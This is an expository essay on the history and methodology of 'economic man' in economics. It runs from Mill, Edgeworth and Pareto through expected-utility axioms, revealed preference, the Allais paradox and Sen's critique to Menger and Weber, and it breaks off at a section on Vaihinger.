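# Economic Man as an Acknowledged Fiction: The Limits of Mathematical Models of Human Behaviour

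## The economic man and why economists called him a fiction

Economic man, or *homo economicus*, is the imagined person of economic theory. He chooses consistently and takes the most effective means to his ends, and in some versions he is also selfish. Economists have reasoned from him for about two centuries, at first about wages, rents and profits, and later about almost anything people choose. Many of them have said openly that no such person exists, but they kept using him, and governments have acted on their conclusions. Anyone who relies on those conclusions therefore faces the practical problem of how reasoning about an imagined person can support claims about real people.

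### From a higher wage to a move

Take an ordinary piece of economic reasoning. A factory in the next town offers a higher wage than anyone pays here, so workers will move. As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Some workers may not have heard of the offer. Others may want to stay near their parents, or dislike factory work, or expect (rightly or wrongly) that the factory will soon close. To get from the wage to the move, an economist has to add a premise about people. The argument then runs:

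- workers always take the best-paid job open to them;
- the factory has a job open for every worker in this town, and pays more than any other employer who would take them;
- so the workers of this town will take jobs at the factory.

An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. The argument about the factory is valid but not sound, because real workers do not always take the best-paid job, and rechecking the logic will not fix that false premise.

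A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, precise enough to work out what follows from it. The argument above contains a very small one. Its premise about workers is an idealisation, a deliberate misstatement or omission that makes a problem simple enough to reason about. The premise is also a fiction, because economists reason from it while knowing it is false. Economists today mostly use rational-agent models, which are mathematical models in which each person chooses the best available option according to their own preferences and beliefs. The mathematics is far richer than the three lines about a factory, but an argument based on these models can still be valid without being sound.

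### Mill's essay of 1836

The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this practice in the fifth of his *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. That essay, on the definition and method of political economy (the older name for economics), had first appeared in 1836. Mill drafted it in his twenties, soon after the historian Thomas Macaulay attacked Mill's father, James Mill, for trying to deduce a theory of government from a few principles of human nature.

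Mill wrote that whenever an economist has shown that a labourer could get higher wages by acting in a certain way, the economist concludes as a matter of course that the labourer will do so. Economists treat the capitalist's profits and the landlord's rent the same way. They consider man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will get it.

Mill gave this man two further motives, a dislike of labour and a desire to enjoy costly things now instead of saving. Mill thought these two constantly hinder the pursuit of wealth, while other desires conflict with it only occasionally. Even in the simple case, Mill's man may well stay where he is if the factory pays a tenth more for twice the hours.

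Mill added that no political economist was "ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus ...". He compared the economist with the geometer. Euclid defines a line as having length but no breadth, and no mathematician believes that a line drawn in ink is like that. The theorems hold exactly only for lines that fit the definition, and the conclusions of economics likewise hold without qualification only for an imaginary case. Mill wished that economists had printed their definition of man at the front of their treatises, as Euclid did with his definition of a line, so that readers would be less likely to forget it.

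The comparison between the economic man and a straight line is weaker than it looks. A surveyor can measure how far a fence departs from a straight line and decide whether the difference matters, but Mill could not measure how far a weaver departs from the economic man.

People can reason usefully from a definition that nothing fits, as they do in geometry. Mill used astronomy to explain why economists should want to do the same. Astronomers could not explain a planet's path until they knew the laws of the force drawing it inward and the force carrying it onward, so they studied each force separately and then combined the two. Human conduct also results from several causes acting together, so an economist who wants to predict it must first know what each motive would produce alone. In matters of business, the economist should isolate the desire for wealth, because it is the main and acknowledged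 aim there. Mill argued that treating the main aim as the only aim is nearer to the truth than any other equally simple assumption.

Mill argued that economists could not rely on experience alone, because social questions hardly ever allow a decisive experiment. To learn that way whether trade restrictions make a country richer, they would need two nations alike in every other respect that affects wealth, one with restrictions and one without. He thought there was no hope of finding such a pair. Economists have since found ways to run experiments on wages, prices and benefits, so this part of his case is weaker now than it was in 1836, but it still mostly holds for the institutions of whole countries.

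### The corrections Mill asked for

Mill thought the deduction gave only a first approximation, which the economist must correct for every other motive at work in the particular case. He borrowed the name "disturbing causes" for these motives and likened them to friction in mechanics.

Some disturbing causes, such as the train fare to the next town and the higher rents there, act through the desire for wealth itself, so an economist can add them to the calculation. A worker's attachment to his parents, however, belongs to another science, and Mill warned that someone who has studied only political economy will fail when he tries to apply it.

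He also thought economists go wrong when they predict a result instead of a tendency. The law of gravity, properly stated, is that heavy bodies tend to fall. A rising balloon is no exception, because it also tends to fall while the air holds it up. In the factory argument, the careful conclusion is that a higher wage pulls workers towards the next town with a certain strength, and that other forces may hold them back.

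That is easier to defend but harder to test. If nobody moves, an economist can always say that the pull was there and something else outweighed it. Mill guarded against this excuse by holding that disturbing causes have laws of their own, so a competent person can estimate their effect beforehand. Where nobody can, the claim about a tendency is of little use for predicting what will happen.

The method also depends on motives adding up as forces do. Mill wrote of adding the effect of special causes to that of general ones, or subtracting it. This works if the desire for money has the same effect whatever other motives are present. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey has pointed to cases where its effect may differ. A boy whose parents start paying him for household chores may stop doing them to help the family and do them only for the money. The payment has then changed his other motive, so adding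 the separate effects of the two motives would give the wrong answer.

Mill also warned that economists might miss a cause nobody had thought of. An economist who overlooks one cause may reason correctly from all the others and end up further from the truth. Mill noted that people tend to mistake a system's neatness for evidence that it is true. He therefore told economists to compare their predictions with what had happened, because a mismatch is often the only sign that something is missing. He compared an economist who does not do this to a geographer who can give the latitude and longitude of every port but cannot tell a sailor where his own ship is. He thought such an economist should hold opinions on policy with "extreme modesty" or have none.

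Mill's defence differs from the one Milton Friedman made famous in the twentieth century, which judges a theory by the accuracy of its predictions and treats the realism of its assumptions as irrelevant. Mill thought the assumption had to be true within its limits, so the desire for wealth had to be a real and strong motive in the cases where he used it.

### Critics give him a name

Mill never used the phrase "economic man". In *The Birth of Homo Œconomicus*, Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay trace the name to his critics. The American economist Francis Amasa Walker introduced it in 1874, in a book review for *The Nation*. He complained mildly that Mill had strayed from his own definition in his later writings by letting in other motives. Walker came to treat the economic man as a skeleton that economists should cover with the flesh and blood of actual societies.

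The Latin name *homo economicus* came from a harsher opponent, the French Catholic economist Claudio Jannet, who wrote in 1878 that this figure was like Rousseau's natural man and had never existed. Jannet thought economists should study the family rather than a more accurate version of the individual, and he accused the English school of leaving out custom, national life, people's ties to places and their sense of right.

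German reformers objected on other grounds. Adolf Held, the secretary of their association for social policy, demanded in the 1870s that economists stop assuming that egoism alone motivates people in economic life. But as Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay observe, Mill had never said that his wealth-seeking man was selfish.

### A machine for pleasure

While critics were naming economic man, economists were giving him a new psychology, turning an acknowledged fiction into a claim about how minds work. William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, first published in 1871, described his subject as "the mechanics of utility and self-interest". He wanted to take economics back to feelings of pleasure and pain and to treat these as quantities. Mill had invoked Euclid to show that the economist's definition of man is arbitrary, whereas Jevons wrote that his own theory was almost as self-evident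 as Euclid's elements once a reader had grasped the formulae.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed the idea of "Man as a pleasure machine" to justify using mechanical terms and mathematics in social science. His unit of pleasure was the smallest increase a person can notice. He imagined an instrument that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve between two dates would give the quantity of happiness. His first principle of economics was that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest".

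Critics still quote that sentence. They less often quote what Edgeworth said about actual people, which was that the man of the nineteenth century was for the most part "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". In a calm moment such a man gives other people's happiness some weight, though less than his own. Edgeworth proposed to express this by multiplying the pleasures of others by a fraction, which shrinks as their social distance from him grows. For one other person, the quantity he maximises would be

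*own pleasure + k × the other person's pleasure*, with *k* between 0 and 1.

If *k*, the weight a person gives his neighbour's pleasure, is 0, he is a pure egoist. If *k* is 1, he counts his neighbour's pleasure as much as his own. If *k* is one half, he will give up one unit of pleasure whenever this brings his neighbour more than two. He calculates equally strictly in every case, so a person can maximise without being selfish. Edgeworth gave the formula for this in the same book as his first principle, that people act only from self-interest.

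### Pantaleoni's real man and Pareto's choosing machine

In 1889 the Italian economist Maffeo Pantaleoni adopted the Latin name approvingly. He argued that if economists have reasoned correctly from the assumption that people seek the most satisfaction for the least sacrifice, their theorems are true within that assumption, whatever people are like. But if people did not have this motive, economics would be a true but idle science.

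Pantaleoni believed that the motive did exist. Drawing on Herbert Spencer's evolutionary philosophy, he argued that creatures that take no pleasure in what keeps them alive, or feel no pain at what harms them, die out, leaving those whose pleasures guide them towards survival. He considered hermits, altruists and people who accept lower pay than they could get "anti-economic", and thought selection would eventually remove them.

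This argument proves less than he wanted. It might explain why food is pleasant and burns hurt, but it does not show that a survivor compares all his options and picks the best. Parents who sacrifice their comfort for their children also leave descendants. Pantaleoni acknowledged that egoists often fail to achieve their aims because they do not know the means available.

His friend Vilfredo Pareto was unconvinced from the beginning. In an 1891 letter, he told Pantaleoni that the pleasure-seeking *homo economicus* did not exist in nature, and that people who trade probably act more from habit than from reasoning. By 1900 Pareto had found a way to describe choices without referring to pleasure. An ascetic may prefer ten strokes of the whip to a good dinner, and an economist can record that choice without claiming that he enjoys the whip more. Pareto wrote that the fact of choice relieves economists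 of having to examine motives. *Homo economicus* became a machine that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

So Pareto had dropped wealth and pleasure, and with them selfishness. He kept consistency and the idea that people's actions are logically suited to their ends. This was most plausible for actions that people repeat often, such as ordinary purchases, because repetition lets them find and correct their mistakes. He did not expect it of all conduct, and for the rest one would also need to study the same person as *homo ethicus* or *homo religiosus*.

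The theory assumes that even this reduced figure has a settled scale of values. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce described an economic man who faces possible actions worth 10, 9, 8 and so on, and takes the one worth 10. Croce accepted the deduction if the scale exists, but asked what would become of it if the scale were an illusion. The question again concerns soundness, since the theory doesn't cover a man who has no settled ranking and makes one up when asked, however logical he may be.

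### Poincaré's letter to Walras

The mathematician Henri Poincaré made a short, sharp comment on the economic man in a reply to Léon Walras, a French economist who had taught at Lausanne and built a mathematical theory of how prices settle in a whole economy. Another mathematician, Hermann Laurent, had objected that nobody can measure satisfaction. Walras then sent his main book to Poincaré on 10 September 1901 and asked for his opinion, according to the Henri Poincaré Papers' *Léon Walras* (2023). Walras later printed the reply in *Économique et Mécanique* (1909).

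Poincaré was more sympathetic to Walras than Laurent was. He wrote that he could say one satisfaction was greater than another, since he preferred it, but that calling it two or three times as great had no meaning without an arbitrary convention. Mathematics could still be used, just as physicists could reason about temperature before thermodynamics, when they too had only an arbitrary scale. Walras could represent satisfaction by any function that rises when satisfaction rises, provided that he eliminated the arbitrary functions before he reached his conclusions. Otherwise the conclusions would depend on the convention and be of no interest. Poincaré also saw no way to compare the satisfactions of two different people.

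He then compared Walras's assumptions about people to those of mechanics, where one often neglects friction and treats bodies as infinitely smooth. "You," he told Walras, "regard men as infinitely selfish and infinitely clear-sighted." He would accept the infinite selfishness as a first approximation, but politely suggested that the infinite foresight might call for some reservations.

Walras added a footnote saying he had already dealt with this. In the passage he cited, he argues that pure economics studies how prices depend on people's preferences, "justified or not", and that it is for other sciences to consider whether a preference is moral or even in the person's own interest.

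That answer deals well with selfishness and with some kinds of error. If a buyer wrongly believes that a tonic will cure him, his demand raises its price just as it would if he were right. But the answer does not resolve Poincaré's doubt. In Walras's theory, each trader adjusts his purchases until the intensity of the last want satisfied by each good is proportional to its price. Walras conceded that no instrument measures these intensities, but replied that each trader measures them himself, consciously or unconsciously. He may do so when choosing between two goods on a market stall, but someone choosing a trade to learn, or deciding how much to save for old age, has to compare wants and prices decades ahead.

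### Four claims that people run together

Poincaré could accept one assumption and doubt the other because they are separate. Writers on economic man often attack or defend him as a single package, when the package may contain up to four claims:

- selfishness: he ultimately wants only his own good;
- consistency: his choices fit together, so that if he prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, he does not then prefer water to tea;
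- foresight: he knows what will follow from each option, or at least how likely each result is;
- unlimited calculation: he can work out the best option from what he knows, however long the working would take a real person.

In *Psychological Egoism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) defines psychological egoism as the view that people can ultimately desire only their own self-interest. An egoist may still want his neighbour to be happy if he wants it for some benefit to himself, so helpful behaviour alone does not refute the doctrine. Egoism is a claim about people's ends, whereas consistency concerns only how their choices fit with one another. Later economists stated the requirement of consistency as exact axioms, none of which refers to selfishness.

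The example of the factory in the next town shows that one of these claims can be true of a person when another is false. A woman who moves there to send her wages to her sister is unselfish, yet she does just what the model predicts. Her neighbour prefers home to money at any wage on offer, so he stays put and is perfectly consistent. A third worker would gladly move but lacks foresight, because he has no idea that the factory is about to close. The ability to calculate is a separate matter too. Two chess players can see the whole board and know every rule, but in most positions neither can work out the best move.

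### Which criticisms hit their target

Critics most often accuse economists of thinking that everyone is selfish. Hudík (2015), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, replies that these critics are attacking a straw man (the *homo stramineus* of the title). He quotes Richard Whately, an early nineteenth-century economist, who held that wealth has no more necessary connection with covetousness than with charity. Whately's student Nassau Senior explained that everybody wants money because it serves any purpose, including public spirit and private kindness. Alfred Marshall later made the same point about saving, which people do largely for their families.

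Hudík is right about Mill, and about Pareto after 1900. Held's attack on egoism does not apply to Mill, who assumed that people desire wealth but left open what they want it for. Jannet's remark that *homo economicus* never existed is no objection to Mill either, since Mill had said the same forty years earlier. It would have been a fair objection to Pantaleoni, who wrote eleven years after Jannet and thought *homo economicus* was real.

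However, Hudík overstates the case when he says that selfishness was never part of the concept. He himself concedes that Edgeworth and Jevons wrote of self-interest in the narrow sense, and that the economist John Elliott Cairnes once equated the desire for wealth with self-love. Amartya Sen in 1977 and Joseph Henrich and colleagues in 2005 quoted Edgeworth's first principle as evidence of what economists assume. An important economist did write it, so they were wrong only if they took it as his description of real people or as the view of economists in general.

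Dropping selfishness also makes the theory less able to predict behaviour. If economic man may want anything, the theory rules out only inconsistent choices. It no longer implies that a higher wage will draw workers, because they might prefer to stay where they are. To make a prediction, an economist has to specify what people want, and often assumes that they want money or goods for themselves. Hudík accepts that this added assumption probably provides almost all of the explanation. Experiments showing that people give money away are therefore not evidence against Pareto's machine, but they are strong evidence against any applied model in which each person cares only about his own income.

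The objections to foresight and calculation are harder to answer, because economists did rely on both. Walras's traders have to balance all their wants, noble or base, against every price. In *On Economic Man*, the economist D. M. Bensusan-Butt examined the assumptions that people are self-regarding, rational and well-informed. He granted that economists need a simplified psychology which cannot be realistic, but still judged the traditional one a "misleading myth", above all for the accurate information and calculation it attributes to people. Poincaré had criticized the same part of the theory.

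## How a person's choices become a quantity to maximise

Pareto's choosing machine depends on a settled scale of values, and Croce asked what would follow if people had none. Economists and mathematicians have since worked out a short list of axioms, the starting assumptions of their proofs, that a person's preferences must satisfy for such a scale to exist.

### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose a weaver can stay at her mill, move to the factory in the next town or work on her uncle's farm. To describe her as maximising something, an economist needs only two axioms, both of which Rodriguez-Sickert (2009), in *Homo economicus*, lists as the core of the modern model:

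- completeness: for any two jobs, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if she finds the factory at least as good as the mill, and the mill at least as good as the farm, then she finds the factory at least as good as the farm.

An economist can use these to build a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For example, the economist can give each job a number by counting the jobs on the list that the weaver considers no better, including the job itself. If the weaver prefers the factory to the mill and the mill to the farm, the factory gets 3, the mill 2 and the farm 1.

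The counting works for any finite list. If she prefers the factory to the mill, transitivity guarantees that the factory is at least as good as every option that the mill is at least as good as. The factory's count also includes the factory itself, which the mill's count does not, so the factory's number is higher. But if she prefers the factory to the mill, the mill to the farm and the farm to the factory, the factory's number would have to be greater than itself.

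The numbers only rank the weaver's options. An economist could replace 3, 2 and 1 with 900, 2 and 1 without changing the ranking. Poincaré had allowed Walras this freedom, and in 1934 the British economists John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand without measurable utility, as *Rationality in Economics* recounts.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best. She does not need to rank the other four and may never do so. An undecided person is also not always indifferent. If the weaver were indifferent between the mill and the farm, a slightly higher wage at the mill would lead her to choose it. If she still cannot decide after the rise, she has no ranking of the two jobs for the economist to record.

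### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a person whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose the weaver has the factory job, and an agent who controls all three jobs knows her preferences. He offers her the farm in exchange for the factory, and she accepts because she prefers the farm. He then offers her the mill for the farm, and she accepts for the same reason. Finally, he offers to give her the factory back for a small fee, and she pays because she prefers the factory to the mill. She now has her original job and less money, and the agent can repeat the same trades.

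A weaver who foresees the offers can protect herself. She knows that if she takes the mill, she will later pay to return to the factory. So once she has the farm, her real choice is between keeping it and having the factory with less money. She prefers the farm, so she keeps it and never pays the fee.

Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments against the standard objections, and uses them to support all the axioms of expected utility, not only transitivity. Even if he is right, these arguments concern the preferences a sensible person would have, and they do not show whether the weaver's actual preferences are transitive.

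### Adding risk

So far the weaver has known what she would get. In their book on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with choices between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. They assumed that people have complete and transitive preferences over lotteries, and in effect added two more axioms:

- continuity: if the weaver prefers the factory to the mill and the mill to the farm, there is some probability *p*, above 0 and below 1, at which she is indifferent between keeping the mill and taking a gamble that gives her the factory with probability *p* and the farm otherwise;
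- independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after an economist mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many parents would say they would not risk a child's life for money, but most of them will accept a small chance of a fatal crash by driving a child across town to save a little on shoes.

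Independence requires a person to ignore whatever would happen in the same way under either choice. This might fail for groceries, since someone may want milk only because she is having tea with it. It might still hold for lotteries, because two outcomes of one lottery never happen together, so neither can make the other better or worse.

With these axioms, an economist can measure utility by offering gambles. Suppose the economist assigns the factory a utility of 1 and the farm 0. If the weaver is indifferent between keeping the mill and a gamble with a 70% chance of the factory and a 30% chance of the farm, the mill has a utility of 0.7. The economist then offers her an even chance of the mill or the farm. Independence lets the economist replace the mill with the gamble the weaver considers just as good, which leaves her with a 35% chance of the factory and a 65% chance of the farm. She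 should therefore prefer a 40% chance of the factory and a 60% chance of the farm to this offer.

The replacement gives the same answer as a weighted average, because half of 0.7 plus half of 0 is 0.35. In general, if a lottery gives outcome *x₁* with probability *p₁*, outcome *x₂* with probability *p₂*, and so on, its expected utility is

*p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)*.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* makes this formula rank the lotteries as the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains that the axioms fix *u* up to a positive linear transformation. An economist may therefore multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add any constant, as people do when they convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The weaver's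 utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 could equally be 120, 90 and 20. On either scale, the step from the farm to the mill is 7/3 times as large as the step from the mill to the factory.

The 70% figure comes from her choices between gambles, so it would be higher if she hated taking risks, even if she enjoyed all three jobs just as much. The theorem therefore does not show that the mill makes her 70% as happy as the factory. Maximising expected utility is also different from maximising expected money. Someone who takes 90 for certain over an even chance of 200 or nothing fits the theory, as long as 90 has more than half the utility of 200.

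A person who satisfies the axioms need not do any of this arithmetic. She evaluates her options "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility", in the words of the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*. Some theorists hold that people really have degrees of belief and desire that determine their choices, but this is a psychological claim that the theorem does not prove. The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the mathematics in 1954 by deriving a person's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences.

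### Reading preferences from purchases

Economists can observe what people buy, but not what they prefer. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define economic man by his observable choices. This approach, known as revealed preference, requires those choices to be consistent, a condition that Hudík states in general terms. For example, someone who takes tea when he could have had coffee must not take coffee on another occasion when he could have had tea. Samuelson's successors extended the condition to longer chains of choices. The approach appealed to the British economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949, in a passage Martins quotes, that if a person's behaviour is consistent, it must be possible to explain it "without reference to anything other than behavior".

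The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to apply the idea to a real list of purchases. Consider a shopper who spends 10 euros a week on bread and cheese:

| Week | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | 8 |

In week 1 she chose the basket with more cheese, although the one with more bread cost 2 euros less. In week 2 she chose the one with more bread, although the one with more cheese was now 2 euros cheaper. If she prefers more food to less, no utility function fits both purchases, because each basket would need a higher number than the other. Had she bought the same two baskets in the opposite weeks, each would have cost her 8 euros when the other cost 10. She would never have turned down a basket she could afford, so her purchases would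 be consistent.

The full test also detects circular preferences that run through several baskets. A shopper reveals a preference for one basket over another if she buys it when she could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such purchases connects the two. She fails the test if she ever buys a basket when one she has revealed she prefers to it would have cost less. Economists call the rule against such purchases the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases passes if and only if some utility function, in which more is better, gives each basket she bought at least as high a number as any other she could have afforded instead.

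Motives no longer matter, because the test uses only prices and quantities. It gives the same result whether the shopper eats the bread herself or takes it to a neighbour.

### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom in 1953 with a pair of imaginary choices. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979), the paper in which they proposed their own alternative to expected utility. They asked 72 people in Israel, where a typical family then had about 3,000 pounds a month, to choose between:

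- 2,400 pounds for certain;
- a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.

They found that 82% took the certain 2,400 and 18% the gamble. The other problem removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving:

- a 34% chance of 2,400, and otherwise nothing;
- a 33% chance of 2,500, and otherwise nothing.

This time 83% chose the chance of 2,500 and 17% the chance of 2,400. Both majority choices seem sensible, but no utility function allows a person to make both. Set the utility of nothing at 0. The majority choices then imply:

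*u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500)*;

*0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400)*.

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern if utility depends only on the money. Kahneman and Tversky found that 61% of individuals contradicted themselves by making both majority choices. In a study of Allais's original problem, which involves millions of dollars, Paul Slovic and Tversky found the pattern in 17 of 29 people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

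Taking the gamble adds a 1% risk of getting nothing in both problems, but that risk matters more to people when the alternative is a certain 2,400. In the other problem, it raises the chance of getting nothing from 66% to 67%, which people barely notice. People may answer imaginary problems differently from how they would choose with money at stake, but Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report that experimenters have confirmed failures of this kind with real payoffs too.

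### Savage corrects himself

Savage had made the same choices as most people when he first considered Allais's problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he described how he then rewrote the options as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. Applied to Kahneman and Tversky's sums, his method gives this table:

| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
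| Gamble with three outcomes | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 33% chance of 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

In each problem, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so Savage concluded that they should not affect his decision. Tickets 1 to 34 offer the same choice in both problems. He therefore reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had corrected an error.

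Savage was treating the theory as advice. On this reading, which philosophers call normative, a choice that violates the axioms is a reason to reconsider the choice. On the descriptive reading, the theory is an account of what people do, and the same choice is evidence against it. Daniel Hausman points out in *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* that chemists do not face this ambiguity, because their theories of molecules cannot also serve as advice.

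Savage's defence works only if the theory is meant as advice. An economist forecasting what people will buy or insure cannot dismiss the 83% by saying they ought to reconsider, since most of them will choose without drawing up a table of tickets.

The axiom is still disputed, even as advice. Allais thought it reasonable to care especially about certainty, and he did not accept that people who chose as Savage first had were making a mistake. Slovic and Tversky gave their subjects written arguments for both positions and found that many still violated the axiom afterwards. Savage's reasoning is strong for someone who cares only about the sum he ends up with, but weaker for someone who would suffer years of regret for giving up a certain 2,400.

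### Sen's rational fool

The Indian economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). He asked what economists could learn from people's choices, even if those choices were perfectly consistent. Under revealed preference, economists define people's utility from whatever they choose. Sen called this an "enchanted world of definitions", in which egoists, altruists and class-conscious militants all appear to maximise their own utility.

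In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Peter and Schmid (2005) list three motives in Sen's own account: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen calls it sympathy if hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, and commitment if hearing it leaves you no worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. A person who acts from sympathy may still be improving his own life, because other people's pain is painful to him, while someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves him worse off.

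Sen illustrated this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one he would have taken, and the first answers, of course, the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" asks the second. If the first boy had been willing to take the small apple out of sympathy, he would have lost nothing by ending up with it. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was right.

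Suppose the weaver would be happier at the factory but stays at the mill because she has promised to train an apprentice. A ranking based on her choices puts the mill first, while a ranking based on her welfare puts the factory first. Her view of what she ought to do may give a third ranking. Sen objected that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's choices, welfare and view of what ought to be done, and wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

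An economist can correctly reply that the weaver's choices still fit a utility function, provided she keeps her promises consistently. Sen's argument does not affect the theorems. But the economist can no longer infer from the weaver's choice of the mill that she is better off there. This matters most when a government relies on people's choices to judge what is good for them.

Sen proposed that economists use several rankings of the same options, and also let people rank the rankings. A smoker may prefer cigarettes to going without, yet also prefer not to want them. By watching what she buys, economists could learn at most the ranking she acts on, so they would also have to ask her and listen to her reasons. Sen accepted that commitment is probably unimportant when people buy most ordinary consumer goods. He thought it mattered much more for how hard people work, and for whether they honestly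 report what a road or a park is worth to them when understating it would lower their bill.

### Whether the theory rules anything out

If economic man may want anything, critics can say that the theory fits any behaviour and so doesn't explain it. Rodriguez-Sickert writes that the idea of rational behaviour becomes an "unfalsifiable tautology" because one can invent a maximisation story for any behaviour after the event. Sen called the theory "remarkably mute" because economists explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour.

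The shopper's purchases of bread and cheese show that the charge is too strong. They fit no utility function of the kind Afriat's theorem allows, and an economist can establish this without knowing what she wants. Sen conceded that the requirement of consistency has "surprising cutting power". It implies, for example, that a shopper with a single best basket will buy the same things if her income and all prices double, because she can afford exactly the same baskets as before.

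Economists can also measure how inconsistent a shopper's choices are. Afriat later proposed calculating how much her budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. In the bread and cheese example the cut is 20%, because with 8 euros a week she could no longer have bought the other basket and had money left over. A shopper whose contradictions disappear after a cut of 1% may only have misread a price.

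James Andreoni and John Miller applied the consistency test to generosity in 2002. They had people divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and varied how much the stranger would receive for each dollar given up. Rodriguez-Sickert reports that most participants passed. A utility function that includes the stranger's payoff can therefore describe those participants' choices.

Passing the test is informative only if the person could have failed it. If a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, and she spends all of it each time, no two baskets she buys can contradict each other. Prices must change enough that she could have afforded each basket when she bought the other. The test also doesn't check independence, so someone whose grocery purchases pass it may still choose as most people did in the Allais problem.

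Consistency is harder to test outside the laboratory. Sen pointed out that a person who eats fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday may simply like variety, and that when two choices are far apart in time, it is hard to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. He thought a poll of economists would therefore find some who believed the theory could not be falsified, others who believed it had so far survived, and others who thought it obviously false.

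An economist can also rescue the theory by redescribing the options. Hudík discusses a diner who orders salmon when the menu offers salmon and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog legs. This looks inconsistent, since adding frog legs should not make steak better than salmon. But the frog legs may be a sign of a good chef, and so of a better steak. Redescription also removes the contradiction in the Allais paradox. If getting nothing after refusing a guaranteed 2,400 is worse than getting nothing when no sum was guaranteed, the two zeros in the derivation need different utilities.

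Neither redescription is absurd, and the one about the chef can be checked by telling the diner beforehand how good the steak is. But the theory can fairly be called a tautology if an economist is free to relabel the options whenever a choice seems to contradict it. To test the theory, the economist has to say in advance which differences between options count and how long tastes are assumed to stay the same, and then accept the result.

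## Arguments for reasoning from assumptions known to be false

The theory of choice sometimes fails a fair test, as it does for most people in the Allais problem. An economist can then drop the false assumption or give a reason for continuing to use it. Economists and philosophers have offered many such reasons since Mill, and some support much weaker conclusions about the world than others.

### Menger's exact laws and Weber's ideal types

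In a book on method that appeared in 1883, the Austrian economist Carl Menger separated two kinds of economic law. Empirical laws are regularities that people observe in actual markets, and they have exceptions. Exact laws have none, because they describe an economy that exists only in thought. For example, Menger held that a given increase in demand must raise a price by a definite amount, provided that:

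- all traders pursue their economic interest to the full;
- they make no mistakes about their aims or the means to them;
- they know every fact that bears on the price;
- nobody interferes with their freedom to trade.

Menger knew that real buyers and sellers do not meet these conditions. Like Mill, he compared his laws to geometry, and thought everyday experience could not refute them.

This protects the laws but separates them from any actual market. Menger would need evidence that Viennese shoppers come close to his four conditions before he could say anything about the price of bread in Vienna. Gustav Schmoller, who led the historical school of German economists, objected that economists should collect far more historical and statistical evidence before they deduced anything.

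The German sociologist Max Weber used imaginary cases that he called ideal types. In a passage that Hoyningen-Huene (2021) quotes in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, Weber explained that a researcher forms an ideal type by exaggerating some features of a situation and arranging them into a consistent picture, which nobody will find anywhere in reality. His first example was a commodity market with free competition and strictly rational conduct. He thought this picture could help researchers form hypotheses, though he did not regard it as a hypothesis itself.

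Weber later described how this works for a stock market panic. The researcher works out what traders would have done if they had stayed calm and rational. She then compares this with what they did, and attributes the difference to emotion. The ideal type can be unlike the real traders and still be useful, because she is interested in the difference. But she has to get the rational course right. If the traders had heard false reports that a bank was failing, calm ones would have sold too, and a researcher who overlooked the reports would wrongly attribute that selling to panic.

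### Vaihinger on useful fictions

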